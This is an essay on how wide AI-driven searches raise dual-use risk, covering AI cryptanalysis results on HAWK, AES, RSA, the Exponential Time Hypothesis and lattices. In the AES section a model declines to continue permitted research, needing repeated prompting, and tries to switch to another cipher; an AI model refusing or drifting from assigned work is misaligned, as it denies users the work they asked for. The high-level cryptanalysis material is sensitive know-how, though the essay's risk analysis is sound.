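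All the main tools were therefore decades old, and what was new was applying them to a question about dots on a page. That is good evidence for transfer between fields, with two qualifications. First, the fields were not so far apart. Erdős's own grid depends on number theory, and mathematicians had already noticed that problems of this kind are connected with it. Second, people may have been looking for the wrong answer. A commentator for the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to the model working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and trying known approaches until one worked. If most experts believed the conjecture, few of them would have spent months trying to refute it, however well they knew the number theory. The number theorist Arul Shankar was more impressed, and told OpenAI that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

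### Borrowed techniques and new constructions

The October 6 release contains at least one other clear transfer. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. The trick replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object that is easier to measure. Sauer recognised it, and two papers that developed it, in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he said "could not be farther apart". He also called the solutions deeply creative.

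The result on the zeta function combines new and existing ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Nobody had expected those methods to get so far. The mathematician Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

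The Unique Games Conjecture, which the same release proved with a formal version in Lean, points the other way. Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002. Imagine a network in which every point must receive one of k colours, and every line has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find: choose a colour for one point, follow the rules to all the others, and start again with another colour if there is a contradiction. But this fails if even a few of the rules have to be broken. The conjecture says that for any small ε there is a number of colours k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of network:

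- networks in which some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules
- networks in which no colouring satisfies more than a fraction ε of them

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture matters because it implies that many other problems are NP-hard too. For example, a method from the 1990s always divides a network into two parts with at least 87.8% of the maximum number of lines between them. Khot and others had shown that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Computer scientists can now stop looking for a better general method if they believe, as most do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

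According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, commented that the proof uses a completely new construction. An expert who knows the usual constructions is well placed to recognise a variation on one, so her comment is strong evidence that the proof did not come from existing work on the conjecture. It is weaker evidence that the idea is new to all of mathematics, because hardly anyone could rule out a similar idea in some distant field.

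The reactions don't show how common each kind of proof is, because they come from people who happened to recognise their own work or problem and who wrote within days of the release. For a proper count, experts would need to trace the ideas in all 372 solutions. They would have to work largely from the finished proofs, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. Even a complete record might not settle every case, since nearly all proofs use old theorems, and people can reasonably disagree about when a new arrangement of known parts becomes a new technique.

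## Why searching widely raises the risk

Very few results from these sweeps could hurt anyone. But a wide search makes so many attempts that it is likely to produce at least one dangerous result.

### Counting pairs

A program that tries each of T techniques on each of P problems checks T × P pairs, so 1,000 techniques and 10,000 problems make 10 million pairs. A program that compares n ideas with one another checks n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each idea can be paired with n − 1 others, and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

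The expected number of dangerous findings is

pairs tried × success rate × share of successes that are dangerous

Suppose a program tries 10 million pairs, one in 10,000 succeeds, and 1% of the successes are dangerous (these rates are invented). On average, it will produce 1,000 findings, 10 of them dangerous. A search of only 10,000 pairs would produce an average of 0.01 dangerous findings, or one for every hundred searches of that size.

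Ten million is a realistic number of pairs. The classification Jung and colleagues used has about 4,500 research topics, or about 10.1 million pairs. The success rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how well the program chooses what to try. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a project in which about 5,000 AI-generated ideas led to 21 genuine innovations, or one in 240. That is about 40 times the rate in the illustration, but a model had produced those ideas because they seemed promising, and arbitrary pairs would succeed much less often.

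Nobody seems to have measured the share of successes that are dangerous, and it may be higher among the neglected ideas that automated matching searches for. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a system that searches for sensible research ideas that scientists are unlikely to think of. The system cannot distinguish combinations that nobody has noticed from those that researchers avoid for ethical or safety reasons. In a dual-use field, it could therefore lead straight to ideas that researchers had deliberately avoided. For this reason, the team used only papers on machine learning, where recombining published ideas carries little risk.

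### More ideas than anyone can test

A successful combination can also become an ingredient in later ones. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this idea. One of his examples is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb. Once the bulb existed, people could combine it with other things to make desk lamps and headlights.

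*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on theories of innovation, considers a model in which people test every pair of ideas and 1% of the pairs produce a new idea. One hundred initial ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61. After several rounds of unremarkable growth, the number of new pairs jumps from 1.6 million in one round to 153 million in the next. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests.

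From then on, progress depends on how many tests people can afford. Weitzman concluded that growth may be limited more by our ability to process ideas into a usable form than by our ability to come up with them. Jones (2021) points out in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that the number of combinations then plays almost no formal role in Weitzman's theory.

This is reassuring as long as tests are expensive. The number of dangerous findings depends on how many pairs people test, so the risk from someone who can afford a thousand tests is the same whether there are a million pairs or a billion. If AI makes tests a thousand times cheaper, the same budget pays for a million of them, and a limited budget no longer keeps most of the list untested. The shortage is then of people who can understand the results. In the illustration, reviewers would have to find 10 dangerous findings among 1,000, and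 any quick filter would also flag harmless ones, while an attacker would need to recognise only one dangerous finding.

Jones's model treats ideas as better or worse instead of useful or useless. In the essay's version, quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. It takes two tries on average to beat 0, six to beat 1, and more than three million to beat 5. If the harm from dangerous findings followed the same curve, a search ten times as wide would produce ten times as many findings above any given level of harm, but the worst one would be only slightly worse. One try in 10 million scores above 5.2, and one in 100 million above 5.6. But there is no good reason to assume that harm follows a bell curve. If its curve falls off more slowly, the worst finding could get much worse as the search widens.

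### Testing the likeliest candidates first

Jones assumes that people can sort through the combinations for free and spend money only on the promising ones. They would need some method of predicting which ones are promising, because there are too many to examine one by one. According to the essay, just 266 ideas can form about as many combinations of all sizes as there are atoms in the observable universe.

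*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models how researchers search for discoveries. A predictive model, which could be an AI system or a scientist's intuition, gives each candidate a probability of success, q. The researcher ranks the candidates by q and tests them from the top until one succeeds. When a success is worth 1 and a test costs c, a candidate is worth testing if q is at least c.

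Suppose the best four candidates have chances of 50%, 20%, 5% and 1%. At a cost of 0.1 per test, only the first two are worth trying, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60%

If each test costs 0.01, all four candidates are worth trying, but the chance rises only to 62%. Cheaper tests hardly help because the ranking had already put the best candidates at the top.

Cheaper tests matter much more if there are many poor candidates. Suppose another 10,000 candidates each have a 0.1% chance of success. Nobody would test them at a cost of 0.01 each, but at 0.001 they all become worth testing, and about ten would succeed. Cheap tests therefore make it worthwhile to search parts of the list that everyone used to ignore, where people are least likely to have thought about the consequences of a success.

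In the model, the researcher stops at the first success, so a search for one drug produces at most one finding. A problem sweep has no such limit, and many agents can work on it at once. Agrawal and colleagues treat the inability to stop early as a drawback of parallel testing, because some tests turn out to be unnecessary. In dual-use research, parallel tests can also produce dangerous findings that the researcher did not need.

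Better prediction can make a search either wider or narrower. It raises the estimated chances of the best candidates but lowers those of most others, so a drug company might rule out a large part of its list. The company would then need fewer tests for each success, but the successes would be no safer. Candidates are ranked by their probability of success, so a harmful idea ranks as high as a helpful one that is equally likely to work.

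The order of testing also changes if some successes are worth more than others. Between two candidates with the same average value, the researcher should first test the one that is less likely to succeed but worth more if it does, since a success would end the search. A practical way to break a widely used cipher is unlikely to be found but would be valuable, so both honest cryptographers and criminals have good reasons to look for it early.

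### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A reviewer can't estimate the danger of a match by adding up the dangers of its parts. US secrecy rules reflect this. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows a federal agency to classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the items don't reveal separately.

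*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a critique written under an earlier version of the order, discusses a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is secret. It is unclear whether a list of 23, or one of 499, would be secret.

The critique also describes a real case from 1982. A newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. A court ordered the Army to release the full list, partly because different people could have requested the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision, accepting the Army's argument that the full list was more sensitive than its parts.

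The critique agrees with the first court. If every item is public, an adversary can compile the same list, so making it secret costs money and protects nothing. If the list does reveal a secret, someone should have classified at least one of its items earlier. When officials decide whether to classify an item, they should assume that its readers are experts who know all the related public information. The critique makes an exception for lists to which the compiler has added expert knowledge, for instance by selecting the reliable items.

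This advice is hard to follow for scientific papers. A paper may be harmless when it appears and become dangerous 20 years later, when somebody publishes another that can be combined with it. An editor would also have to check each new paper against every existing one, which no editor can do. But the imaginary reader who knows everything is becoming more realistic, since a language model comes much closer to having read everything than any person does.

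Idea matching also makes it harder to distinguish compiling a list from adding expertise. A program that picks one pair of ideas from 10 million adds no facts, but its selection is valuable. The critique rejects keeping an ordinary list secret just because an adversary would need a lot of work to reproduce it, and mentions a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years. AI further weakens the case for such secrecy, because an adversary with similar software might repeat the work in an afternoon.

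The rule would rarely apply to AI discoveries. The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, and it bars agencies from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A company that finds a dangerous link between two published papers would usually have to decide for itself what to do.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, most of them white, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black one to luck rather than careful policy.

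To show the role of luck, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. They could not have kept it secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but people learned this only by doing the physics.

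Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

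If each ball in the urn has a chance p of being black, the chance of drawing no black ball in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the risk of drawing at least one black ball is about 10% after 100,000 draws and 63% after a million. In this model, AI adds to the danger just by speeding up the draws.

Critics object that each discovery changes how dangerous the remaining ones are. Medical advances over the past century have reduced the risk of a pandemic caused by people, so some discoveries that would once have been black balls may now be grey. If so, the chance of drawing a black ball can fall as the search goes on, and the order of discoveries matters. Bostrom accepts part of this, since he says a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology becomes affordable. Researchers also choose where to look, but usually by the chance of success or the size of the reward,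 neither of which has much to do with safety.

The urn also concerns far greater harm than most dual-use findings could cause. A fast way to break a popular cipher would be a disaster for many people, but they could eventually switch to another cipher, so the method would probably be a dark grey ball. Someone can reject Bostrom's hypothesis and still worry about the ten findings in the illustration.

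### Clusters, targets and defences

The illustration uses an average, which can be misleading if successes come in clusters. Unlike an earlier theory of search, Agrawal and colleagues assume that different candidates' chances of success are correlated, so a success with one combination is informative about others. Suppose dangerous findings come in clusters of 100 and one search in ten finds a cluster. The average is still 10 per search, but nine searches in ten find nothing dangerous. If the findings were independent, only about one search in 22,000 would find none.

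Clusters therefore make harm less frequent but more severe. Many cryptographic systems rely on the same few mathematical problems, so one new technique could weaken a whole family of systems at once. But a cluster could also be ten versions of the same weakness, which engineers could fix with a single change.

Most of the danger may also lie in a few known problems. Suppose that only 50 of the 10,000 problems in the illustration could lead to a dangerous result. Adding 10,000 harmless problems would double the number of pairs without adding any danger. Doubling the number of techniques from 1,000 to 2,000, however, would raise the number of attempts on those 50 problems from 50,000 to 100,000. In that case, a longer list of problems is much less worrying than a longer list of techniques.

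A company could take advantage of this by leaving out the 50 problems or having experts check every result on them. They are only 0.5% of the problems, so this would take little effort, and it would probably be very effective against the obvious risks. It would not help with a harmless-looking question in number theory whose answer speeds up an attack on a cipher. Nobody would know to list a problem for a connection that has not been noticed yet, and idea matching exists to find such connections.

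The same search also finds defences, such as better ciphers and new treatments. If a search twice as wide produces twice as many dangerous discoveries and twice as many defences, the world may not become more dangerous. Much depends on how quickly each can be used. An attacker may need only one method that works, while defenders have to replace a weak cipher in every device that uses it, or take a new drug through years of trials. But defenders who find a weakness first can start repairs before they publish it, though someone else may find it in the meantime. Wide searches are therefore most useful for defence when the people who run them can also fix the weaknesses they find.

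### Cheap proofs and expensive experiments

How soon a wider search becomes more dangerous depends on the cost of checking a result. In mathematics, Lean can check a formal proof for almost nothing, so most of the money goes into finding and writing the proof. For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues roughly estimated a computing cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. At that price, a serious attempt at each of 10 million pairs would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, so even mathematicians need a ranking. But the top 1,000 pairs would cost at most $1 million, which a large criminal gang could afford as well as a university.

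Experiments are much harder to scale up. Even in machine learning, where an experiment consists of running a program, *Jr. AI Scientist* reports having to test about ten ideas to find one that worked, and warns that many academic laboratories can't afford to test ideas on a large scale. Laboratory work in biology and clinical trials usually cost far more. Every Cure's staff have assessed only a tiny fraction of the pairs that its models score.

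Biology is thus still in the situation Weitzman described, where extra ideas change little because nobody can process the ones they already have. This is now only partly true of mathematics, so a wider search raises the risk sooner there, most of all in cryptography. In biology, most dangerous hypotheses would stay untested in a very long list, though a high rank could still draw an attacker's attention to one.

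The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A correct proof may describe only an asymptotic attack, which could be useless against real keys.

In biology, meanwhile, checking hypotheses may get cheaper. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe "self-driving labs", in which an AI system proposes a hypothesis, a robot tests it, and the system uses the result to choose the next test. In April 2023, the Canadian government awarded one of the largest research grants in its history to automating chemistry in this way. The three economists expect progress to be uneven. In *AI in Science* (2026), they find that the benefits of AI differ between fields and between stages of research, and that tools for designing things are stronger than tools for coming up with questions.

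Cheaper experiments would remove an important safeguard. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that misuse has historically required hands-on skills that people rarely learn outside professional laboratories, and that AI systems connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted users get around this requirement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that one system can now connect several stages of research, from searching the literature to planning experiments, fixing problems and controlling the equipment. Even so, the owner of an automated laboratory can refuse to run an experiment, a safeguard that is missing when someone checks a proof privately on their own computer.

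## What AI systems have found in cryptography

In the second half of 2026, AI companies published a series of results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic systems. One result led the designers of a proposed signature scheme to withdraw it. Others reduced the resources needed for known attacks, or showed that some of the problems behind public-key cryptography are easier, for large enough keys, than experts had believed. None of the published results lets anyone read messages or forge signatures on a system that follows current standards. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on the foundations of cryptography, treats practical effects of this kind as the test that matters.

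### HAWK

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the general public, found a much faster attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third round of a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in 2022 to find additional signature schemes. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

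Cryptographers measure a system's strength by the number of steps the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, that number fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break because the number of steps still grows exponentially with key size. But the attack roughly halves the exponent, so the designers would have to double the key size to restore the strength they had promised.

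HAWK's main attraction was efficiency, and doubling its keys to offset the attack would have removed most of it. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme from the competition. Nobody's data was at risk, since no product used HAWK, and the attack does not work on other lattice systems. Late failures like this are fairly normal. In an earlier NIST competition, a laptop could break one candidate, SIKE, in an hour.

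The way Mythos Preview found the attack is more worrying than the loss of HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools that anyone in the field could have used, but more thoroughly than people had. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work.

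### Seven rounds of AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used shared-key cipher. It scrambles a message by applying the same operation in repeated rounds. AES-128, the version with 128-bit keys, has ten rounds. Nobody knows a practical attack on all ten, so researchers attack shortened versions to estimate the full cipher's security margin.

Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version, making it 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the measure. The improved attack is still impossible to carry out. According to Green, it takes 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, and the attacker would first have to get someone to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice under the secret key. A billion computers, each encrypting a billion messages a second, would need more than a million years to do that. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013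 and doubts that the full speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail.

The model at first declined to try, on the grounds that researchers had studied AES too heavily for it to find anything. An Anthropic researcher had to prompt it to continue several times, and once had to stop it from switching to a different cipher. The key idea came after about three days of work on the seven-round version. The whole project took about a week and again cost roughly $100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times what Leech and colleagues estimate for an average result in OpenAI's October release. That is too expensive for anyone to attack thousands of ciphers on the chance of finding something.

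Checking the result took much longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, because nobody can run the attack to test it. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running its code on a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge. The code recovers the key in a few hours. Practical attacks are therefore quick to check, while impractical ones often take much longer. This helps attackers, because they only need the practical ones.

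Anthropic then tried other ciphers, and some of these attacks do run on an ordinary computer, though again only against shortened versions.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in the full cipher | Effect of the new attack |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 200 to 800 times faster, still impossible to run |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | Recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | Recovers a key in practice |

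The cipher LEA is an international standard for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) messages. This is a far bigger advance than the one on AES, but LEA has probably been studied far less. LEA's 11 remaining rounds still protect its users, and Anthropic announced the attack before it had finished analysing it. Anthropic's other improvements, to attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, were all less than tenfold.

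### Old RSA keys

In November, Google DeepMind published two findings on RSA with 1024-bit keys, which are numbers of just over 300 digits. These keys are obsolete, and NIST's recommendations have long ruled out using them for new signatures, though they still allow people to check old ones. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. DeepMind's AI agents worked under human guidance, and the team included two outside experts on factoring, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé.

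One finding is about forging a signature without learning the private key. Many standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. Experts knew that padding made forgery harder, but not how much harder when an attacker can choose what a device signs. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, padding gives no protection in some settings.

*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two agents repeated a forgery to measure how much computation it required. Another group had carried out the forgery in September on a 1024-bit test key, using 1,380 core-years (the work of one processor core for 1,380 years) over five months. The agents needed 391 core-years and finished the computation in 3.2 days. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs. Most of the reduction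 came from better code and better organisation of the computation, not from a new way to attack RSA.

Even 391 core-years is less than 0.1% of the 500,000 to a million needed to factor the key. But the agents attacked a simulated signing device. A real one would have to answer about four billion requests from the attacker, and its owner might well notice. For a harder case, in which the attacker controls less of what the device signs, DeepMind estimates that a new method is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one. Nobody has yet run that method at a realistic key size.

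The other finding would help someone factor many 1024-bit keys at once. DeepMind calculates that it reduces the computation needed for each additional key about 30-fold compared with earlier bulk-factoring methods. The shared preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, so the method doesn't help someone who wants to break only one. Nobody has implemented it.

Much of the progress on RSA has been of this practical kind. In September, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and factored RSA-896, a single 896-bit number that serves as a public challenge. The work required no new theory and, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

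Google's Cogentic, a system of many AI agents, produced a theoretical result with no practical use to an attacker. In November it proved a limit on the time an algorithm needs to factor any whole number, improving on the best proven limit, from 1992. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports an explanation by Charles Guillemet of the hardware wallet maker Ledger that the proof concerns the number field sieve, the factoring method people already use. Mathematicians had relied on unproven assumptions to predict how fast the method runs, and the proof removes those assumptions without making the method any faster. The recommended key lengths for RSA already took that speed into account.

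### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest case of one result spreading to other problems began with a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but all of them still took about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where c is a fixed number above zero.

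In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some c above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. Many researchers went on to use the hypothesis as an assumption. If they could show that a fast method for another problem would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, they had a good reason to stop looking for a fast method for that problem.

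On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that they reached the result independently. The new algorithms take *subexponential* time, which means that the exponent in their running time grows more slowly than n. For any constant c > 0, they need fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

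In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility, a number that OpenAI does not give. OpenAI's paper contains two versions of the algorithm. The version in the main text tries every possibility for any puzzle with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the speed stated in the main theorem, tries every possibility below 2^131071 variables and clauses, a clause being one of the conditions on the list.

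The number 2^131071 has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no computer could store a puzzle big enough to benefit from the algorithm. On every puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm does what the crudest possible program would do, and existing software is much faster. Anthropic's version is no more practical, because it beats exhaustive search only above 10^10000 variables (Voss 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*).

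The thresholds belong to particular algorithms, so other algorithms could lower them. About a month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler, self-contained 18-page refutation. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. A simpler proof is easier to improve on, though it doesn't necessarily come with a faster algorithm.

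### From logic to elliptic curves and lattices

A new method for solving logic puzzles matters to cryptographers because any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be rewritten as a logic puzzle. This includes the search for a private key that matches a public one. But the rewritten problem can be much larger. If the search for a 256-bit key becomes a puzzle with a million variables, the new method may solve that puzzle much faster than older methods do and still be no faster than attacking the key directly. Someone therefore had to work out which cryptographic systems the new method could attack faster than existing methods.

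Within days, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, had an answer for elliptic curves, the basis of a widely used alternative to RSA. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that their algorithm solves the underlying problem for curves over prime fields, with numbers b bits long, in an expected time of

2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4))

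The best earlier general methods took exponential time, or about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256, a common 256-bit curve. In November, a team at Zhejiang University followed with a version that does not rely on chance, though it depends on an OpenAI construction that the company had not yet described. Other researchers used the refutation in attacks on structured lattices, which underlie the main post-quantum standards.

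All of these attacks are asymptotic. Even ignoring the size of the logic puzzle, they gain little, because the formula only divides b by the fourth root of its logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, the divisor is about 1.7 for a 256-bit key and 2 for a 65,536-bit key. It doesn't reach 3 until the key has 2⁸¹ bits, more than all the world's computers could store. The O in the formula also hides a constant that multiplies the exponent and could far outweigh such a small gain.

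Szeider's threshold is a more basic obstacle. OpenAI's algorithm gives an attack no advantage until the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, and no key in use produces a puzzle remotely that big. Neither of the papers on elliptic curves estimates how much computation an attack on P-256 would take, and nobody has publicly recovered a key this way. But cryptographers had good reason to think that the best attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve must take exponential time, and they now know that it need not.

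### Anthropic's lattice papers

The four papers that Anthropic published on November 30 are closer to systems in everyday use. NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it.

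Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the calculations more efficient. Systems that use unstructured lattices are slower, but they may give an attacker less to exploit. Cryptographers have long known about this trade-off, but the best practical attacks don't use the structure, so it seemed to reduce security only slightly.

One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum algorithm that does exploit the structure. For certain problems about structured lattices, it takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. If n is the degree, a measure of the size of each structured part of the lattice, the number of steps is

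n^O(log n)

as long as the number of parts, called the rank, stays the same. The table compares the simplest function of this kind with an exponential one, again with logarithms to base 2. The figures illustrate rates of growth and are not the costs of any attack.

| Degree n | n^(log n) | 2ⁿ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Designers who believed that an attack had to take exponential time would expect a moderate increase in n to add a great deal of security. The same increase adds much less against a quasi-polynomial attack. This theoretical difference is serious because people expect to rely on this family of systems for decades.

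The formula underestimates the steps needed to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because it leaves out a constant in the exponent and the rank adds to the exponent too. Using only their degree of 256 gives 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarmingly few. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, estimated the number of operations required after using AI models to make the attack as efficient as it could. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even for the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a scale the panel calls "galactic". The attack is much slower than the best ones already known, which are already far beyond practical reach, and it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

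The attack's advantage appears as n increases, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing the rank. Users can therefore choose a higher level without increasing n.

None of this guarantees that the standards will stay safe. Ryan answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks them, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. It is unclear whether those improvements will make a real system easier to break. The attack could need 2⁵⁰⁰ times less computation and still be useless, but a new idea that made it work well at a degree of 256 would be more serious. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, though it still counts them among the strongest public-key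 systems available.

CIRG advises people to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems in far fewer operations. It also recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining systems that rely on different mathematics, and building in cryptographic agility, the ability to replace algorithms quickly. NIST has already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Ryan advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack.

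Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG regards the findings as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems can resist quantum computers. The theorems will keep their value whatever happens next. The failure to find an attack is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how thoroughly the models searched.

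### How much breadth explains

Breadth could have produced these results in at least two ways. A model that has read widely might apply a technique from a distant field, or a developer might try so many targets that the model is bound to break some of them. The public record supports the second explanation better than the first, but supports neither very strongly for the best-documented results.

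Mythos Preview began its work on HAWK with an extensive literature review, which made up for its supervisor's lack of expertise in lattices, but the tools it used were familiar to specialists in HAWK's field. The attack on AES extended a long line of papers on the same kind of attack, and most of the measured gain on RSA came from better programming. The AES project was nearly the opposite of a problem sweep, in which a model moves on when a problem proves difficult. The researcher told the model to keep working on AES when it would have moved on.

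Persistence better explains much of this. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cryptanalysis, suggests that such agents could end "security by scarcity of human attention," in which a scheme looks strong mainly because few qualified people have had time to attack it. Green similarly thinks that too few people have studied even the older problems in public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. HAWK had passed two years of review, but 60 hours of concentrated work by many copies of a model may have given that particular question more attention than it had received before.

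The paper also argues that cryptanalysis suits AI unusually well because the feedback is exact and immediate. This is true of attacks that run to completion, like those on HAWK and LEA, but much less true of the attack on AES, which took two people a month to check.

The evidence for trying many targets is better. After its first two successes, Anthropic broadened its search and soon had results on LEA, Serpent and several other targets. With academics at three universities, it also built CryptanalysisBench, which tests models on many different schemes. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes the team's report that models found a previously unknown attack on the encryption scheme SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. Neither scheme is well known outside the field, which fits the idea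 that wide searches do best where few people have looked.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, Google's Cogentic produced six papers on subjects from number theory to game theory with no human involvement after the initial prompt, and Google published them all on a single day. Readers can't tell from the papers alone how many other problems the system attempted.

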